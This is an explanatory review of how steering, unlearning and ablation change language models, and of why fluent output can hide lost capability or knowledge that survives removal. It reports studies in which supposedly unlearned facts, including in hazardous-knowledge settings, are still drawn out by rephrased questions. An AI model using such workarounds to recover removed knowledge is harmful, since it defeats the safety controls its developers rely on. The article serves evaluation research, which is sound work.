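# Fluent Output That Hides Lost or Remaining Capability After Steering, Unlearning and Ablation

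## What the three interventions do and the two errors a fluent answer can cause

Machine unlearning is further training or editing that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a language model and leave the rest in place. In the TOFU benchmark, researchers train a model on facts about invented authors and then try to remove some of those facts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, tested gradient ascent and negative preference optimization this way on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered that the father of one invented author, Takashi Nakamura, was a mechanic and his mother a florist. After gradient ascent, it answered the same question by repeating the word "always". After negative preference optimization, the model could still write sentences. It had originally learned that another invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, writes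 her books in English to reach a global audience. When asked about her language after unlearning, it answered, "She mainly writes in English."

The first model is obviously broken, but the second looks fine. The usual scores also suggested that the second had forgotten the fact, because the probability of the original answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06 and the word overlap with it from 1.00 to 0.20. However, the model still gave the fact in different words.

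Steering, unlearning and ablation are interventions that change a trained model's weights or internal activations to alter what it knows or does. Steering shifts the model's behaviour while it runs, unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge, and ablation removes or zeroes part of the model. One reason to make such changes is privacy law, such as the right to be forgotten in the EU's data protection regulation. Another is to remove dangerous knowledge about pathogens or cyberattacks. All three interventions can leave the model fluent, meaning that its text is still grammatical and natural, whether or not it is true or relevant. Someone who judges the changed model by its prose can therefore make two errors, overlooking the loss of a capability it should have kept or failing to notice that it still has one the intervention was meant to remove.

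### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model then picks one, typically by taking the most probable token or by drawing at random according to the probabilities (*Failure by Interference*, 2025). It appends that token and runs the model again, and no step in this loop checks the answer against the facts. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it.

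A model's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes from each text it processes. Steering changes only the activations, while the unlearning methods below change the weights.

GPT, Gemini and Claude all use a design called the decoder-only transformer, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). In a transformer each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. A layer (or block) has two kinds of component. Its attention heads read the vectors at the current and earlier positions and carry information from one position to another; its feed-forward block works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that came in. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language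 Models* (2024) gives the update for one layer as

h_new = h_old + a + f

where a is the combined output of the attention heads and f that of the feed-forward block. The running total h is the residual stream. Components in different layers have no other way to pass information to each other, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out. After the last layer, a final matrix turns h into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits become the probabilities.

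Llama 2 7B Chat has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and its residual stream at each position is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Because the layers only add to this vector, it is easy to interfere with it by adding another vector or leaving out one of the terms.

### Steering

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The direction v stands for some behaviour, and the number α sets how far to push and which way. A common recipe for v is contrastive activation addition, from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They take a multiple-choice question and append the answer letter that shows the behaviour, then take the same question with the letter that shows its opposite. They record the activations at the answer letter in both cases, do this for many questions, and subtract the averages:

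v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

The two prompts in a pair differ by one token, so most of what they share cancels out. The earlier *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used only one pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. Averaging over hundreds of pairs gives a less noisy direction.

At run time, steering adds the vector, scaled by α, at every position after the user's prompt. Panickssery and colleagues prompted Llama 2 with the opinion that people should eat only dessert at every meal. With a sycophancy vector added at α = 2, the model called this a great idea. At α = −2, it declined to recommend the diet and discussed sugar and fat. Setting α to zero restores the original model.

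They also found that both a GPT-4 grader and human readers rated the text worse at larger multipliers, and therefore kept to a limited range. Steering strength, the size of the change to the activations, therefore matters, but α alone is a poor measure of it because activations are longer vectors in some layers and models than in others. The same α can be a much larger relative change in one layer or model than in another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. A value of 0.2 means the added vector is a fifth as long as the average activation.

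### Ablation

Ablation removes part of a model. In the update formula above, ablating an attention head sets its share of a to zero, and ablating a whole layer sets both a and f to zero, so the residual stream passes through unchanged. Ablation can also zero individual weights, which engineers call pruning when the aim is a smaller model.

A fourth target is a single direction in the activations. If v is a vector of length one, then

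h′ = h − (h · v)v

subtracts from h exactly the part that points along v, and leaves everything at right angles to it. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, use this formula with an adjustable multiplier on the subtracted part. If v carries, say, the difference between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, later layers can no longer read that difference off this direction. They may still find it elsewhere, since nothing guarantees that a model keeps a piece of information in one place.

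### Unlearning

An unlearning method starts with two collections of text, a forget set containing the knowledge to remove and a retain set containing the knowledge to keep. The ideal result is the model developers would get by training from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large model is far too expensive, so the methods below approximate that result.

Gradient ascent (GA) runs training backwards. Let p be the probability that the model gives to an answer in the forget set. Ordinary training minimizes −log p, which makes the answer more likely. GA minimizes the opposite:

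L_GA = mean of log p over the forget set

Because log p has no lower limit, training can keep improving the loss by lowering p, even from one in a million to one in a billion and beyond. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows in a simple classifier that training pushes p down about as strongly after the model has stopped giving the answer as it did before. In the paper's TOFU runs with plain gradient ascent, general performance quickly fell to zero and the output turned to gibberish.

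Their own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), puts a brake on this. Write p₀ for the probability that the original model gave to the same answer, and β for a positive constant:

L_NPO = (2/β) × mean of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is GA's gradient multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r = p/p₀. At the start, r and the factor are both 1, so NPO matches GA. With β = 1, the factor falls to about 0.18 when the answer is ten times less likely than at the start, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundred times less likely. NPO therefore has little further effect on answers it has already made unlikely. As β approaches zero, the factor stays near 1 and NPO becomes GA. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the drift toward collapse is exponentially slower under NPO. Researchers often add a term to either loss that trains the model normally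 on the retain set, to preserve its other behavior.

GA and NPO both act on the probabilities that come out of the model. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) acts on activations inside it. One picks a layer, draws a random direction u of length one, fixes it, and trains the weights to minimize

L_RMU = mean of ‖h_F − cu‖² + a × mean of ‖h_R − h_R⁰‖²

h_F is the activation on forget-set text, h_R is the activation on retain-set text, and h_R⁰ is the original model's activation on the same retain-set text. The constant c sets how far the random target is from the origin, and the number a sets how much weight the retain set gets. The first term pushes all forget-set activations toward one meaningless point, and the second keeps retain-set activations close to their original values. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) uses the example of a TOFU author whose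 father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If the activations for both facts reach the same point, the later layers receive the same input for both parents, so the model has to answer both questions the same way, perhaps by giving both parents one occupation or by not answering.

### The tests

Evaluations of these interventions draw on a fairly small set of benchmarks.

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from the humanities to the hard sciences. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020).
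- HellaSwag tests common sense: which of several endings continues a passage most plausibly?
- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, consists of 8,500 grade-school maths problems in words.
- TOFU, from Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, has 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, and the task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.
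- WMDP, from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, has 4,157 four-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. (*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts only about 3,670.) After successful unlearning a model should score about 25%, the rate for guessing.

MMLU, HellaSwag and WMDP only compare fixed answers. For a WMDP question, the evaluator takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest logit as the model's choice. For HellaSwag, Raj compares the average log-probability per token of each ending. The model doesn't have to write anything in either case. A model that can only repeat "always" might in principle still pass, as long as the correct letter's logit stays slightly higher than the other three.

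GSM8K requires the model to write a solution. In one of its problems, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total by calculating 24 and adding it to 48. Standard solutions take two to eight calculations, and an early mistake usually makes the later results wrong, so GSM8K can detect damage that a four-option multiple-choice test misses.

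TOFU does some of both. It measures the probability the model gives to right and wrong answers, and the overlap between the correct answer and the text the model writes. Because the authors in its questions are invented, the model can't have read about them before the experiment, so Maini and colleagues can train a reference model that has never seen the forget set and compare the unlearned model with it. The comparison matters for cases like Hsiao Yun-Hwa's, where one correct answer of "English" is weak evidence that the model still holds the fact, because "English" is a fair guess about any author. TOFU also includes questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the world in general, to show how far any damage spreads.

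### The two errors

How well the text reads is a separate question from whether the model has a capability. Evaluators need to test both the capabilities that should remain and those that should be gone.

| What is true of the model | Text reads well | Text reads badly |
|---|---|---|
| Should stay, and the model kept it | Intended result | Ability present but hard to use |
| Should stay, but the model lost it | **Hidden damage** | Visible damage |
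| Should go, but the model still holds it | **Residual knowledge**, easy to miss | Residual knowledge behind gibberish |
| Should go, and the model lost it | Intended result | Knowledge gone, answers useless |

Collapse, the visible breakdown of output into repetition, gibberish or empty answers, belongs in the right-hand column. An evaluator who sees it at least knows that something is wrong, but can't tell from it what the model still holds. The "always" model no longer states what Takashi Nakamura's parents did for a living, so that knowledge is at least suppressed, meaning that it doesn't appear in ordinary answers. It may also have been removed, meaning that the model no longer holds it at all. A page of "always" is compatible with either, and so is a polite refusal. Maini and colleagues point out that a model may decline every question about a person even though someone could still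 extract the information.

One model can have both hidden damage and residual knowledge, because the two concern different knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues give a clear example of the damage with their method CUT, a close relative of RMU that pushes activations away from those for "expert" prompts and toward those for "novice" prompts. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, CUT lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. Overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.33 to 7.20. But accuracy on MMLU's virology and computer security questions fell steeply, and much of that is introductory material that the model should have kept. Li, Pan and colleagues also looked for residual knowledge by training simple classifiers on the activations to pick out the right answers, but the classifiers did only slightly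 better than chance.

That is somewhat reassuring, but a simple classifier can miss knowledge that a stronger method would bring out. Dang and colleagues are more cautious about their own variants of RMU, which they say may only mask the hazardous knowledge and leave it in the weights. One variant, using a random direction, lowered Zephyr's WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing, and its MMLU score from 58.4% to 55.9%. If the hazardous knowledge is still in the weights, the model has lost some general capability without losing the knowledge it was meant to forget.

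## Why fluent text survives damage and what fluency scores measure

In TOFU, the father of the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer. A model that answers a question about him can copy "the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa" from the question. A verb, an article and a noun or adjective come next, a pattern that appeared millions of times in the model's training data. Only "civil" depends on knowledge of the father, because "engineer" is easy to predict after it. A model that has lost the fact can write "chef" instead of "civil engineer", and the sentence will be just as grammatical.

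Words like "civil" are a minority even in answers written only to state facts. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, counted the tokens in TOFU's forget-set answers that carry the information unlearning should remove. These made up 25.5% of the tokens when the task was to forget 2 authors and 28.2% when it was to forget 20. Most of the facts took up only two to six tokens. Some answers contained no such tokens. For example, the dataset's correct answer to a question about which authors influenced the invented writer Moshe Ben-David is that no definitive information is available. Ordinary prose probably has a smaller share than TOFU, since most of it doesn't answer factual questions.

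Zhai and colleagues also tested how much of a fact an intervention has to suppress. Working with Llama 2 7B and 10 authors to forget, they suppressed only the first three tokens of each fact. They measured success by forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one never taught the forget set. A value near 1 means that the test detects no difference between the two. Forget quality was 0.71 with the first three tokens, 0.63 with all tokens and 0.11 with three tokens chosen at random. The difference between 0.71 and 0.63 is too small to mean much. But the low value for random tokens suggests that a few tokens in the right place determine whether the model states the fact, and that an intervention doesn't need to suppress the rest of the answer.

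### Function tokens and factual tokens

Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Un-learning*, distinguish function tokens, such as "is" and "the", which hold a sentence together, from factual tokens, which carry the information to be unlearned. They had GPT-4o label the tokens in TOFU answers, then weakened the model's attention and measured which kind degraded more.

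An attention head scores each earlier token and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. Zare Zade and colleagues divide the scores by a number τ, the temperature, before that conversion. Suppose two earlier tokens have scores of 4 and 0. At the normal setting, τ = 1, their weights are 98% and 2%. At τ = 2.3, the value they chose for TOFU, the weights are 85% and 15%. As τ grows, the weights approach an even split, and the head can no longer pick out the relevant token.

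As τ increased, the loss on factual tokens rose far more steeply than the loss on function tokens. (The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token.) Smoothing only layers 6 to 8 had the same effect. Zare Zade and colleagues explain this by frequency. Function tokens are very common in the training data, and a model can predict them from a broad impression of the context. A particular fact appears in few documents, and to recall it the model has to attend to exactly the right words, such as the author's name. Above τ = 4, the output was almost always gibberish. The useful range was often between 2 and 3, where the model failed to recall the facts but still wrote coherent sentences.

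They state forgetting and fluency as two separate conditions. Let p_old be a probability from the original model and p_new one from the changed model. The changed model has forgotten a fact if, at each position t that holds a factual token,

p_new(correct token at t) ≤ ε

where ε is small, roughly the chance of a lucky guess among plausible names. It has stayed fluent if, at each position that holds a function token,

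−log p_new(token at t) ≤ −log p_old(token at t) + δ

so that the loss there rises by no more than a small amount δ.

A model can meet both conditions because they apply to different tokens. Zare Zade and colleagues offer a proof that attention smoothing can bring this about. In it, forgetting holds above one temperature and fluency holds below another. The hardest part is showing that these ranges overlap, which requires the first temperature to be no higher than the second. The proof assumes this, and the evidence for it comes from the experiment.

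Neither condition rules out the two errors. The fluency condition doesn't cover any factual tokens, so a model could meet it after losing thousands of facts outside the forget set. The forgetting condition covers only one wording of a fact in reply to one question, so a model could meet it and still give the fact in other words or in reply to another question. The division into two kinds of token is also rough, because a grammatical word sometimes determines which fact a sentence states, as "not" does in "she was not convicted".

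Where the fact used to be, the model still has to write something. Zhai and colleagues work out what happens under methods such as gradient ascent. Say the correct token had probability p_t and the runner-up had p_s. If training drives p_t to almost zero and doesn't change the odds among the other tokens, the runner-up ends up with

p_s / (1 − p_t)

If "civil" had a probability of 0.90 and "chef" had 0.06, removing "civil" and rescaling the rest raises "chef" to 0.60. The runner-up is usually a word that already fit that place in the sentence, so the model gives a confident, grammatical answer that is either false or a synonym of the true one. In practice, training also changes the other tokens' relative probabilities, and enough training makes the output break down.

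### Ten tokens in two hundred

Many fluency scores are averages over a whole text, which can hide a severe loss on a few tokens. Perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss per token, is the standard example. Suppose the original model has a mean loss of 2.0 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) on a 200-token text, which gives a perplexity of e^2.0, or 7.4. Ten of the tokens are decisive, such as names, dates and the results of calculations. The original model's loss on each of these is 0.5 nats, a probability of 0.61. An intervention raises that loss to 3.0 nats, a probability of 0.05, and leaves the loss on the other 190 tokens unchanged.

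- Total loss before: 200 × 2.0 = 400 nats
- Total loss after: 400 + 10 × 2.5 = 425 nats
- Mean loss after: 425 / 200 = 2.125 nats
- Perplexity after: e^2.125 = 8.4

The model has gone from usually getting the decisive tokens right to getting about one in twenty, and perplexity has risen by 13%.

Perplexity would also rise from 7.4 to 8.4 if the loss on every token increased by 0.125 nats. But in that case the probability of each decisive token would fall only from 0.61 to 0.54, and the model would lose none of its knowledge. An evaluator who has only the two perplexities can't tell which of the two changes happened.

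The effect depends heavily on how many of the tokens are decisive. If 56 of the 200 were, matching the 28% that Zhai and colleagues found in TOFU answers, the same fall in their probability from 0.61 to 0.05 would roughly double perplexity, from 7.4 to 14.9. Perplexity is therefore a fairly sensitive test on text that contains many of the facts in question, but a weak one on general prose.

### Small errors over many steps

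Much smaller changes can harm calculations and other work in several steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will get all ten steps of a problem right with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. At 95% per step, the probability is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For eight steps, the length of the longest standard GSM8K solutions, it falls from 92% to 66%. These figures assume that errors are independent and never corrected, so real results will differ somewhat.

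Perplexity would hardly change. If each of the ten steps depends on a single token in a 200-token solution, a drop in per-step accuracy from 99% to 95% adds about 0.04 nats to the loss on each of those tokens, which raises perplexity on the correct solution by 0.2%. The model still writes the same kind of solution in the same style, but it fails about 40% of the time instead of 10%.

Compounding errors make multi-step work fragile in general, but which abilities suffer most also depends on what the intervention damages. Zare Zade and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama 3 8B forget a group of real people, while also training it normally on a retain set. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions fell from 63.8% to 58.8%, while accuracy on GSM8K's multi-step math problems fell from 75.5% to 27.1%. When they used negative preference optimization instead of gradient ascent, MMLU accuracy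 fell further, to 53.5%, but GSM8K accuracy fell only to 69.3%.

### Perplexity

Evaluators use perplexity in two ways. In one, the changed model reads a fixed text it didn't write, often from Wikipedia, and gets a single score for how well it predicts that text. This is also a common check on pruned models. Besides the averaging problem, this test has the drawback that the changed model never writes anything. At each position it receives the correct preceding words, even if it would have written different ones. When the model generates its own text, each mistake becomes part of the input for the next token, so a model with decent perplexity can still get stuck in a loop.

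In the other version, the changed model generates text and an unmodified model computes the text's perplexity. This does test the output, but low perplexity means only that the text is predictable. After fifty repetitions of "always", the fifty-first is close to certain, so a long loop can score better than a well-written paragraph. A false sentence also scores well if the scoring model assigns its words high probability.

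Perplexity can still be a sign of lost knowledge. An intervention that weakens the model everywhere will raise its loss on both function tokens and factual tokens, so perplexity and accuracy get worse together. To tell whether this has happened in a given case, researchers can check perplexity against question-answering accuracy, as the PreUnlearn study does.

### Repetition counts

A count of repeated words needs nothing but the generated text. Zare Zade and colleagues use token entropy. If a text is n tokens long and f_i is the share of the text that the i-th distinct token takes up,

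TE = −Σ f_i log₂ f_i / log₂ n

The score ranges from 0 for a text that repeats one token throughout to 1 (100 when reported as a percentage) for a text in which every token is different.

Token entropy matters because a collapsed model can do well on the usual forget-set scores. A model that writes only "always" has low word overlap and gives the correct answer a low probability. In the same experiment with real people, one version of gradient ascent added a penalty for drifting from the original model on the retain set. Its answers about the people to forget scored zero for word overlap, probability of the correct answer and entailment (the share of answers that imply the correct one). By those three measures it had forgotten perfectly, but its token entropy was also zero, a sign that its output had collapsed.

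Zare Zade and colleagues take the harmonic mean of five measures, including token entropy. A single low value pulls this average down, and a single zero makes it zero, so the collapsed model got an overall forgetting score of zero. Without token entropy, the same calculation would have given it about 63 out of 100, roughly twice the original model's 32.

But a bad answer can easily score well on token entropy. The measure ignores word order, so shuffling a good answer into nonsense leaves the score unchanged. It also favours short replies, which have little room for repetition. Another model in the experiment had learned to answer forget-set questions with refusals such as "I don't know". On questions about comparable people it should have remembered, it scored 100 for token entropy, against 88.5 for the original model. Yet the overlap of its answers with the correct ones had fallen from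 78.2 to 2.6, and its entailment score from 62.3 to zero. Most likely, it had begun to refuse questions about everybody and scored 100 because a short refusal uses each word once.

### Gibberish classifiers

A gibberish classifier is a separate model that scores how much a text resembles real language. It can detect disorder that a repetition count misses, such as a string of unrelated words. Zhai and colleagues report the classifier score from OpenUnlearning, a shared framework for comparing unlearning methods, for answers about the forget set. Higher scores are better. OpenUnlearning's developers have also tested the framework's metrics.

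The score does fall when a model's output collapses. On Llama 2 7B, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set lowered it from 0.86 to 0.23. Model utility, which combines several measures of how well the model answers questions outside the forget set, fell from 0.63 to 0.36, so in this case the broken text correctly indicated wider damage.

On Llama 3.1 8B, however, five of the eight unlearned models scored higher than the original on fluency, and all five scored lower on utility. The gap was largest for the model trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour one set of answers over another. That model's fluency was 0.88, against 0.85 for the original, and its utility was 0.55, against 0.63. The mismatch arises partly because the two scores come from different questions, and partly because a classifier trained to spot gibberish cannot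 lower the score of a well-formed answer for being false.

A model can also be incoherent on one question and fluent on another that asks for the same fact. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, used RMU to make Llama 3.1 8B forget the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. When they asked for it directly, the model produced stray words and numbers. When they asked about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books", it answered in a complete sentence that he was a civil engineer. A fluency classifier would rate the first answer as broken and the second as fine, even though the second reveals the fact.

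### Plausibility under a model never taught the facts

TOFU's reference model is trained without the forget set. An evaluator can also use it to score an unlearned model's answer by computing the average probability per token that the reference model gives that answer. Gibberish scores low, and so does a grammatical answer of the wrong kind, such as a city in reply to a question about a profession. A gibberish classifier would accept the grammatical answer.

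The reference model was not trained on any text about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. "Chef", "judge" and "civil engineer" are all plausible answers for it, and whichever is most common in similar sentences will score highest. A leaked fact may therefore score as well as an invented one. A high score shows that a model without the fact could have given the same answer, but not that the unlearned model has lost the fact.

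The score is more informative about authors in the retain set, whom the reference model has learned about. A false answer about one of them contains at least one token to which the reference model assigns a low probability. How much that token lowers the score depends on the length of the answer, as it does with perplexity. If the score uses a geometric mean, replacing a true token with a probability of 0.9 with a false one at 0.01 lowers the score of a ten-token answer by more than a third and that of a 200-token answer by about 2%.

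### Language-model judges

A language model can also judge answers, either by grading one or by choosing between two. In principle it could check anything, including the facts, but what it does check depends on its instructions and on what the evaluator shows it.

Dang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to compare the outputs of pairs of unlearned models. They asked it to choose the more grammatically correct response, listed symbols, repeated punctuation, random characters and nonsense as signs of a bad one, and told it to "ignore factual correctness of the responses". The prompt template includes the two responses but not the question, so the judge cannot assess relevance either and could prefer a fluent answer to a different question.

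Those instructions suit the study's purpose, which was to compare text quality separately from accuracy. In its variants of RMU, a direction that stands for a concept, such as truthfulness, often gave more grammatical answers than a random direction did to WMDP questions, which cover knowledge the model should lose, but less grammatical answers to MMLU questions, which cover knowledge it should keep. Accuracy alone would have missed this difference. The result is only a win rate, though. One of two nearly unreadable answers can still win, and two excellent answers that differ only in truth should tie.

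### The AxBench score

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, has a judge model give three grades to each steered answer. Concept expression is how clearly the answer contains the concept that the steering should bring in. Relevance is how closely the answer relates to the instruction, and fluency is how well it reads. Each grade is 0, 1 or 2. The score is their harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

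with S = 0 if any grade is 0. An answer that is full of the concept and relevant but unreadable has grades of 2, 2 and 0. The ordinary average would be 1.33, while the harmonic mean is 0. With grades of 2, 2 and 1, the harmonic mean is 1.5. A researcher therefore can't get a good score by raising steering strength until the model writes about nothing but the concept, because relevance or fluency will reach zero first.

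None of the three grades is for truth. Suppose the concept is gardening and the instruction is to explain how to find the area of a triangle. The steered model writes: "Picture a triangular flower bed. Multiply its base by its height, and you have its area." The answer leaves out the division by two, so every area it gives is twice what it should be. It is still clearly about gardening, it addresses the instruction, and it reads well. With 2 for each grade,

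S = 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 2

which is the maximum, and a version with the right formula would get the same. Some judges might mark the answer down for the error anyway, but nothing in the three definitions calls for it. If steering has damaged the model's mathematics, this score can stay at its maximum.

In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) adapt the AxBench approach for unlearning. They take the harmonic mean of the fluency and concept grades and three accuracy scores: MMLU, the hazardous questions (where lower accuracy counts as better), and harmless questions from the same field. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the prompts, on topics such as encryption and malware, and graded the answers.

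In one test, fluency grades picked up damage that multiple-choice questions missed. RMU was used to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU accuracy stayed at 61.15%, and accuracy on school and college computer science went from 54% to 55%, but the fluency grade on the cybersecurity prompts fell from 1.27 to 0.68. The model could still choose correct answers about as often as before, but its writing on cybersecurity had become much worse. The combined score fell from 61.3 to 52.5, almost entirely because of the drop in fluency. With the original fluency grade, the unlearned model would have matched the original's 61.3. False answers can also lower the combined score through its accuracy terms, provided that the questions cover the knowledge the model has lost.

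## Steering: how much capability is lost while the text still reads well

Steering is useful when it is strong enough to produce the behaviour but weak enough that the model still writes well. Estimates of how much capability the model loses at these settings range from almost nothing to more than a quarter of the questions it used to get right. The estimates vary partly because the loss really does differ between methods and strengths, and partly because some tests barely detect the effects of steering.

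### Choosing a strength within a budget

Raj sets a limit on the loss of capability and looks for the strongest useful steering within it. The experiments apply contrastive activation addition to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (two Llamas, a Mistral and a Qwen) and seven behaviours, among them sycophancy, refusal and a preference for short-term reward. Each behaviour can go up or down, which makes 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. For each of them, Raj follows the same steps:

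1. Find the layer where steering moves the behaviour most, ignoring capability. The behaviour score is the probability that the model gives to the answer showing the behaviour when the only alternative is its opposite.
2. At that layer, try strengths of up to 2 in steps of 0.5, and measure the change in accuracy on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.
3. Discard every strength that might cost more than the budget on any of the three benchmarks. From the rest, take the one with the largest change in behaviour, or leave the model unsteered if none of them helps.
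4. Freeze the layer and the strength, and test them on new data. A failure at this stage never reopens the choice.

"Might cost" has an exact meaning here. A strength α passes if

min over the three benchmarks of L(α) ≥ −ε

where L(α) is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy, and ε is the budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Suppose that on 1,500 MMLU questions the steered model gets 60 wrong that it used to get right, and 45 right that it used to get wrong. Accuracy has fallen by 1 point, but the interval reaches down to about −2.3 points. This strength passes with a 3-point budget and fails with a 1-point budget. If the model had lost 50 questions and gained 50, accuracy would be unchanged, yet the interval would still reach down to −1.3 points and the strength would fail the 1-point test.

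The strict budget therefore leaves little room for steering. With a 1-point budget, Raj's rule left the model unsteered in 32 of the 56 combinations. Of the other 24 settings, 23 still shifted the behaviour on new data, but only 9 stayed within the budget there. Some of the 24 had probably passed the first time by luck. Raj also warns that failures at this budget may reflect wide intervals more than real damage. With a 3-point budget, the rule selected a steering setting in 55 combinations, and 40 of these settings passed both checks on new data. Raising the budget to 5 points increased the share that passed only from 73% to 77%.

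The change in behaviour was much more stable. Across all the chosen settings, the average gain was 0.125 on the data used to choose them and 0.124 on new data.

### What the budget did not protect

Raj then evaluated the settings from the 3-point budget on two tests that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%.

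Both changes can come from the same modest damage. A 6.63% rise in perplexity is an extra loss of 0.064 nats per token, or about 13 nats over a 200-token text. The total would be about the same if every token became slightly harder to predict, or if five decisive tokens fell from a probability of 0.61 to 0.05 and the rest stayed the same. On GSM8K, if errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 95.6% of the time solves about 80% of five-step problems, and one that gets each step right 93.1% of the time solves about 70%. That loss of 2.5 points per step would fall within a 3-point limit on a test of single steps.

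The 10.24-point fall on GSM8K is an imprecise estimate. Raj used only 64 questions, so the fall amounts to between six and seven questions. If steering made a model get ten more questions wrong and three more right, its score would fall by 11 points, with a 95% interval from about −22 points to just below zero. Unsurprisingly, only 14 of the 56 conditions individually support a fall, and the intervals for the other 42 include zero. Averaging over the 56 conditions reduces the uncertainty, but they all share the same 64 questions, so it helps less than it would if each had its own. There is good evidence that scores fall more on GSM8K than on the three protected benchmarks, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

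Stronger steering did more harm. Raj ranked the conditions by strength relative to the size of the activations. The rank correlation with the loss on Wikipedia text was 0.82, and with the loss of GSM8K accuracy 0.57. (A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly.)

Steered models can also fail to end their answers in free writing. Raj gave the models 24 prompts for each of three behaviours and let them answer at length. When steering pushed Llama 3.1 away from refusal, 7 of its 24 answers were still running after 4,096 tokens, as were 5 of 24 when steering pushed it toward hallucination. Raj had selected these settings to limit losses on multiple-choice benchmarks, which don't test whether a model stops writing. Raj dropped the affected prompts before a judge model graded the rest, so the behaviour grades cover only answers that ended.

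Steering's effect on the behaviour itself did not always carry over to free writing either. It did for sycophancy, where the judge's average on a scale from 0 to 4 was 1.35 with steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering toward it. But the hallucination grade rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. From the multiple-choice scores alone, a reader would have expected it to fall in one of the two cases.

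### Well-written answers to a different question

A steered answer can also read well but have little to do with what the user asked. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* with SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics. They tested 23 methods on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Each method had to bring a given concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions, and GPT-4o-mini gave each answer the three AxBench grades, for concept, relevance and fluency.

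Eleven of the metrics measure side effects. They cover relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, instruction following, truthfulness, social bias, unsafe answers and needless refusals. Yang and colleagues convert each loss to a share of the metric's range and average the eleven. An average of 0.10 means the metrics got worse by a tenth of their range on average.

The activation methods were compared with a prompt baseline. For each concept, a language model writes a short instruction to include the concept in the answer, and this instruction is placed before the user's question. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt on either model without also causing more side effects. A-PSR, which learns how strongly to steer at each token and acts on every layer, expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt, but its average side effect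 was 0.11 on the small model and 0.12 on the larger one.

Weighting eleven such different metrics equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. In 99.8% of them on the small model and 99.9% on the larger one, no method beat prompting. When they drew weightings concentrated on a few metrics, the shares fell to 89% and 92%. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

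The separate grades for relevance and fluency are the more telling part for anyone who judges a model by its prose. These are the changes on the 2-billion-parameter model for English instructions, each on the 2-point scale:

| Method | How it intervenes | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | instruction in the prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
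| A-PSR | learned vector, strength varies by token, all layers | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| LoReFT | learned change to a few dimensions, four layers | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 |
| RePS | vector learned from preferred and rejected answers | 0.919 | 0.479 | 0.169 |
| DiffMean | difference between average activations | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |
| PCA | main axis of variation in examples of the concept | 0.244 | 0.252 | 0.358 |
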